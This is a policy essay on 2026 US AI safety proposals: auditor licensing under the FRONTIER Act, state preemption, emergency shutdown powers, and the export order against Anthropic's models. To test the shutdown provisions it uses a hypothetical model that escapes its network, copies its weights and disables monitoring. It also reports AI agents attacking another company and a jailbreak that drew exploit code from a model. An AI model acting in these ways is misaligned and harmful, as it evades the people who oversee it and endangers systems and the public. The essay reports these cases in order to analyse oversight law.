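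### How an IVO gets its license and uses it

A yearly audit shows whether a company kept its promises, while an IVO judges whether the promises were good enough. Suppose Birch promises to ask every new model 20 questions about pathogens. Birch passes the audit if it asks them, but the IVO has to decide whether 20 questions can reveal that a model would help someone make a weapon.

To get a license, an organization would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check them, how it would keep up with new models, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Nobody has a reliable test for some of the dangers, so an official who read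 "ensure" strictly might not license anyone.

The bill defines a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. For example, if a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and the IVO valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $1 billion. The model would pass if it were expected to bring $5 billion in benefits, even though the people who benefit may not be the ones who die. The definition doesn't require the IVO to calculate this way, but it also doesn't set any level of risk that benefits cannot outweigh.

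Birch would choose its own IVO. The bill doesn't say who pays, but presumably Birch would, since it has to "retain" the IVO. For the yearly audit, the bill bans making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the section on IVOs has no such ban. The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest and funding could add one, and could also make it harder for Birch to replace a strict IVO with a lenient one.

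The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. It would examine Birch's internal use of its models as well as its public releases, which matters because a company may use a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. Birch could impose security rules, but only narrow ones to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to disclose any serious limits on its access.

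At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to Birch and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Birch couldn't ask the IVO to soften it first. If the IVO reported on March 1 that Birch's protections against biological misuse were inadequate, Birch would have until March 15 to describe what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. By March 31, Birch would have to send the findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary.

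Birch can keep selling the model throughout. It can be fined for denying access or missing a deadline, but ignoring the IVO's recommendations is not on the list of violations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, though that phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

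The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was materially misleading, it lost its independence, it seriously departed from its plan or legal duties, or its methods became obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

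That last rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict, because recommending a remedy protects its license, but its client may prefer fewer recommendations. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its license and its client for years before anything exposed it. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless an injured victim, or the family of someone who died, could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

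### An office in one line

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to complete three rulemakings, each with public comment. The first would set minimum requirements for frameworks, the second would cover the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The office responsible for this work doesn't exist yet. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the bill establishes the position in a single line of its definitions. The registration fees would cover only the cost of registration.

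Delay matters because the duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the rules take six months and the first license takes another six, Birch could wait until two years after the Act became law to hire one. If nobody gets a license, the duty never starts. The duty could also start before there are enough IVOs, because licensing a single IVO with room for one client would begin the one-year wait for every very large developer.

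### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the general idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Under their plan, a government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and take licenses away from those that failed.

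A market of private regulators works best when the government can measure results. If private regulators oversaw self-driving cars, officials could count the accidents under each one. They can't compare IVOs by counting disasters such as engineered pandemics, so they would have to judge each IVO by its methods, which is the kind of work the market was supposed to spare the government. A developer, though, can easily compare the IVOs' prices and how much trouble each would cause it.

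The FRONTIER Act also gives IVOs less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have. An IVO can recommend a correction and report a failure to the government, but cannot make binding rules for its client.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, nevertheless praised the bill as a way to create a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes (*What They're Saying*, Lori Trahan's office). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment gave a more modest reason that is easier to accept. He argued that outside evaluation would show the government how companies use their own models and build expertise beyond the executive branch's hurried work. Birch's IVO would provide both benefits even if it never had a competitor.

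California adopted two related laws in September 2026. SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary scheme in which state-approved private bodies would certify AI models, giving the models' developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. That version was close to Scherer's 2016 plan, with private certifiers in place of an agency. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry helps customers and officials identify auditors, while an IVO license under the FRONTIER Act would also require an official to judge whether the auditors' methods work.

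### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much bigger proposal on June 4, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It had four titles, on frontier AI, workers, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. A single bill might have gone to eight House committees, so they split the draft into 11 bills and put the main safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

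| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in Commerce | New Under Secretary, in Commerce |
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |
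| State laws it would displace | Those aimed at the development of AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long it would displace them | Three years | Permanently |

The draft bill broadly banned retaliation against employees and contractors who lawfully report violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office. The July bill dropped this ban. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, called the omission odd, since any member of the public can report an incident to the Under Secretary. An engineer at Birch could use that channel, and Birch could then fire the engineer. The loss is serious because most reports in this system come from the company itself.

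Most of the people quoted in the press release from Trahan's office favored the bill on balance, as would be expected from such a source. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he expected it to be hard to pass.

### Who may regulate when Congress does

Preemption caused the biggest dispute. Trahan's office argued in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the June draft would turn the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. But the draft would have displaced laws that it did not replace, including, Saxena reported, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*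 (2026). They feared that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state measures.

The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. They could probably also keep a voluntary certification scheme or a registry of auditors, since neither forces a developer to do anything.

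It is unclear whether "new" refers to obligations that states create after the Act passes or to any that go beyond the Act. Lori Trahan's office wrote that the clause is aimed at existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which suggests it would block those too.

The clause protects AI developers of every size. The federal government would not require Cedar to hire an auditor, and no state could require one to check Cedar's management of catastrophic risk.

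The timing makes this worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, also wanted states to keep their laws until the federal replacements were ready. Such a delay would be easy to write into the bill, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out.

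The case for a national standard is strongest where state rules differ only in form. Reporting one incident on 20 forms with 20 deadlines does not make a developer's AI safer. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that inconsistent requirements would hurt smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument applies poorly to the main duties in the FRONTIER Act, which begin at $1 billion in AI spending. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

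On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposed broader preemption and called three years a lifetime in AI. The July bill would have no time limit.

### Trahan's revisions of November 19

Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19. The bill would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, whose head the Senate would confirm. The government would assign evaluators to developers and could issue corrective orders. Federal rules would become a minimum that states could exceed.

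These changes answer several of the main objections. An evaluator that the government assigns cannot lose a client by being strict. Corrective orders would prevent Birch from ignoring a warning until the danger became imminent. But assignment also removes much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark were counting on. The evaluators would be more like inspectors who happen to work for private organizations, and the government would need to know enough about them to assign them well.

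Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) called the new approach to state law "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but exempted companies that had not yet released a model. Its law would be stricter than the Act on deadlines but weaker on coverage. A court could compare the two laws provision by provision, but companies would then have to follow parts of both, which the industry wants to avoid.

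Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, so details such as who would pay the evaluators remained open. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under the reported version, companies would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. The term means the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. These duties could cover the sort of research that Cedar does in private, if they apply to companies without revenue.

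### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan spent November rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not endorsed her changes.

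If both chambers don't pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan could get a bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate she would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, including at least four from Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

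The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in February it opposed Fiefia's Utah bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. Trump's June order on AI security also expressly rejected mandatory licensing of models, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* noted. The July bill avoided that objection by licensing auditors instead of models, and it offered the industry a single national standard in return for new duties. Trahan's revisions would add orders to developers and remove much of the single standard. They would make the bill a stronger safety law but give Republicans less reason to vote for it.

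## Who could order a model stopped under the 2026 proposals

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act can warn the government about a dangerous model but can't switch it off. Four 2026 proposals would give somebody that power: section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a "kill switch" bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a draft by the AI company Anthropic, and the outline of a SAFE AI Act. The first three are drafted bills.

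| | FRONTIER Act (July) | AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control | Imminent risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act |
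| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Determination that the incident occurred | Enough to persuade the judge |
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate, after consultation | When the judge rules |
| Length | 45 days, then 90, renewable | No limit | Not public |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | Not public |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then a trial court | Petition to the department; appeals court | Not public |
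| Internal use | Covered | Unclear | Apparently covered |

Birch, the imaginary developer with $15 billion in revenue, has a model it uses only for its own research. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, an outside evaluator reports that the model has broken out of its closed network, copied its weights to a rented server and disabled some of the monitoring, though nobody has been hurt so far.

### Commerce acts alone

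Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to every frontier developer, even one like Cedar that has no revenue and needs no auditor. An order can be narrow and might, for example, let Birch keep using the model on computers with no internet connection.

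The U.S. House bill text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to be near even if the disaster itself is further off. For example, a model that might help someone attack a power grid next year arguably presents a risk today.

The size of the danger is harder to prove. An escape isn't enough unless it could lead to harm on the scale the Act counts as catastrophic. *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that a developer must report a loss of control that harms nobody, but the government can act only on large events. The copy of Birch's model on the rented server probably meets the test if the model is good at breaking into power companies, but it doesn't if the model can only sort research papers.

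As Birch's IVO, the evaluator must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and its 72-hour limit could run until 5 p.m. on Monday. But if it calls on Friday, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that night, on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. The Secretary would normally have to give Birch notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time.

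A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Birch has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules for suspending suppliers, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low bar. The Secretary, who issued the order, also makes the final ruling on whether it was justified.

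The provisional order lapses seven days after that ruling. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of the facts and reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include an assessment that applies them, which gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any.

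The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so Birch couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill expressly counts the President among those officials. An official who gave a different reason, such as the export-control concerns behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic, might still be able to act outside section 8.

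### Homeland Security acts after an incident

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that no existing law guarantees this ability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

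The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a covered incident had occurred. These incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Birch's model seems to have done at least two of these things. DHS could prove that from Friday's logs, without predicting how many people the model might kill, so this trigger is much easier to meet than the one in the FRONTIER Act. It may be too easy, since a shopping agent that buys the wrong brand might be pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that DHS's response must be proportionate to the incident.

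It's unclear whether the bill covers Birch's model. A covered company must offer a covered system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) took this to mean that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. But a system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost over $100 million, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it. Birch could therefore qualify because of the models it sells, which would let DHS act on the one it keeps in-house. DHS could settle the question when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days. Cedar sells nothing, so the bill wouldn't cover it on either reading.

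The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before Lieu introduced the bill, and Broadband Breakfast noted that the breach began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but it would be better for the bill to say so than for DHS to have to argue it during an emergency.

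DHS could act by Monday if it knew about the escape, but the bill gives Birch 15 days to report it and doesn't require any evaluator to notify DHS. If the evaluator did notify DHS, the department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then issue an order the same day.

The order would have no end date. Birch would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. Birch would also have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, and nothing in the bill makes it wait for DHS's answer. Birch could therefore challenge this order in court sooner than it could challenge a provisional order from Commerce.

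The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin saw signs that kill switches might attract a supermajority in Congress, which could let Congress override a presidential veto of the bill.

### Commerce asks a judge

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and that no other part of the government could suspend one. A suspension would require a danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of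 the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that no disclosed incident had yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. However, a risk of such harm would be enough for the government to act.

The evaluator would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could not stop the model alone, so its lawyers would have to go to court. They would need a sworn statement from someone who understood the logs and could explain why the escaped copy threatened a disaster. If the evaluator finished on Friday and called at once, the lawyers could go to court over the weekend, and a judge could plausibly stop the model by Monday.

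Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and would let the government block models that testing shows to be unsafe. Those checks would come before Birch's model started work, while the October draft provides a way to stop it afterward.

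### An outline and a compulsory test

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It proposes a targeted emergency authority, which suggests orders against particular models or uses rather than a general halt. A court can apply only the words of a statute, so whether anyone could stop Birch's model by Monday would depend on how the eventual bill defined an emergency, what proof it required and how it treated internal use.

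Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require a test but would not create a power to order a model stopped. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, so the agency could check whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Birch never planned to release its model, so the test would probably not apply.

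### Carrying out an order

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argued that writing a shutdown power into law is easier than knowing what evidence should trigger it and whether the shutdown procedure works. On Friday night, the government would need engineers who could tell an escape from a misconfigured network. They would have to read Birch's logs, establish what the model could do and estimate what a copy might do next. The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists this consultation among the new office's many jobs.

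Confirming that a model is off is also difficult. Birch can stop every copy on its own machines and cancel the passwords the model used, but it can't switch off a copy on a stranger's server. Someone has to find that server and get its owner to shut the copy down. Inspectors shouldn't rely only on Birch's logs, even for its own machines, since this model has already disabled some of the monitoring. They could compare the logs with network traffic and the cloud provider's records.

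Lieu's bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act for checking whether a developer has obeyed an order. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets heavy penalties for disobedience but no procedure for detecting it. Lieu's bill would require Birch to preserve the weights and the system's automatic activity logs, and to confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then have to verify this by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic work.

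The government's lawyers would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them precisely enough for Birch to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would then have to give Birch all the information behind the order and defend the order at a hearing within weeks.

### Judicial review after *Loper Bright*

Until 2024, federal courts usually accepted the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can still expressly leave a definition to the agency.

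Courts still defer to agencies on facts and technical judgments after *Loper Bright*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could overturn a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Even a judge who would have decided differently would mainly ask whether Commerce had considered the relevant evidence and given a sensible explanation. The Supreme Court held in a 1983 case about nuclear waste that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise.

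Suppose Commerce concludes that the copy of Birch's model will probably attack a power grid within eight months. A court would give that prediction considerable weight if Commerce's experts could support it, but the judge would decide independently whether a danger eight months away is "impending". A vague trigger therefore leaves Commerce unsure of its powers until a court rules.

Suing would not suspend the order. Birch also couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until Commerce had issued a final one, unless it claimed that section 8 or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse, a court might never examine the evidence, but Commerce couldn't repeat the order without materially different facts.

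Anthropic's draft would change the judge's role, because Commerce would not have issued an order for the judge to defer to. Commerce would presumably have to prove the danger before a model was stopped.

### Speed against judicial approval

The case for letting an official act alone is that software spreads quickly. Birch's model could make another copy while lawyers were looking for a judge. Lieu said in August that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A mistaken order against an internal model would also do relatively little harm, since Birch would lose some research time but no customer would lose a service. That argument is weaker for a model that hospitals and banks use every day.

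The case for having a judge decide is that the Secretary of Commerce works for the President, who may have a grudge against the company. This concern is plausible because the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026. Forty-five days without its main product could badly damage a developer, even if the government then dropped the case. A judge with life tenure has less reason to care about such quarrels, but also has less technical help.

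Judicial approval can be quick. Judges approve search warrants at night, and federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. Outside working hours, an engineer who can explain the logs may be harder to find than a judge, but Commerce would need that engineer's help to make a sensible decision even if no judge were involved.

Combining an immediate agency order with prompt court review would probably work best. Under American foreign-intelligence law, the Attorney General can authorize emergency electronic surveillance immediately, but must apply to a court within seven days. Congress could similarly let Commerce stop Birch's model on Friday night, with the order expiring the following Friday unless a judge extended it. This would stop the model as quickly as the FRONTIER Act would, and Birch would wait one week for a judge instead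 of more than six.

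## The export order that halted two Anthropic models in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, to give the government an early look at powerful AI models without making developers ask permission to release them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license for two of its models.

In an executive order, Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency would assign based on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials would choose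 together. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from the technology industry (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore can't treat the testing framework as a licensing power, but section 5 preserves all the powers they already had under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports.

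### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company would need an "individually-validated license" until further notice to transfer either model to any country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

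Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. A French student in Chicago, for example, has an American internet address and may well pay with an American bank card.

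Applying for a license would not have helped much either. Export license applications took an average of 62 days in 2025. At that pace, one filed that evening would have been answered in mid-August.

### How an export rule reached a chatbot

Commerce normally publishes its export rules, so a company can look up whether it needs a license to send a product to a particular country. With an "is-informed" letter, the department privately tells one company that it needs a license for a transaction the published rules may allow without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before adopting a broader public rule.

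Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

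Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it is reasonable to worry about what Chinese military intelligence could do with it. But that worry is an odd basis for a license requirement that also covered people in other countries with no apparent link to Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

In the letter, Commerce also assumed that using a model counts as exporting it. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under Commerce's theory, if a Canadian engineer in Seattle asked Fable to repair a program, Anthropic would have exported Fable to Canada.

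Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the regulations a long way. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown pointed to three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 in which Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce didn't already have that power.

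Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this, and enough answers could give a rival some of what it would get from the weights. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat handing over that version as a deemed export.

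The critics seem to have the better reading of the regulations. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what the statute means without deferring to Commerce. But Commerce dropped the license requirement a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with little to decide.

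### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions. Officials later told Axios that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for industry and security, told Congress in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

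Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. It essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which programmers do every day to keep systems secure. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

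Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order deprived criminals of very little, because they could use one of these other models.

Those tests came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and they don't fully answer the concern. A method that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might also work on a harder one that only Fable could do. Anthropic said this method did not, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. An outside tester could check this by trying the same method on harder targets. Anthropic reports that Commerce's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Fable's old and new safeguards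 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the shutdown, especially since Kessler named CAISI when lawmakers asked who had assessed the risk.

The shutdown also took Mythos away from cybersecurity defenders, whom it had helped find flaws before attackers did. By June 14, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

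### The return in two steps

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to organizations on an attached list, those organizations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable, even though it had the stronger safeguards. Anybody could sign up for Fable, whereas officials could name every organization that would get Mythos.

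Anthropic spent the two weeks after the shutdown training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main one. It reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models in a letter of June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that he did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to:

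- give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- assign staff to work alongside the government's testers;
- investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and report them;
- provide computing power for government testing and research.

Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is unusual here because Anthropic supposedly needed no permission to release the model. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos.

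### The bureau behind the letter

Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce responsible for export controls. He testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licenses, but BIS doesn't need their agreement to send an is-informed letter like the one that blocked Anthropic's models.

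BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal year 2026 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Its enforcement unit accounts for $122 million and 299 positions, Kessler told the committee (2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). For 2027, the bureau has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions in total (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). Subtracting the new posts from 1,077 suggests BIS has somewhat under 700 positions today, some of which may be vacant.

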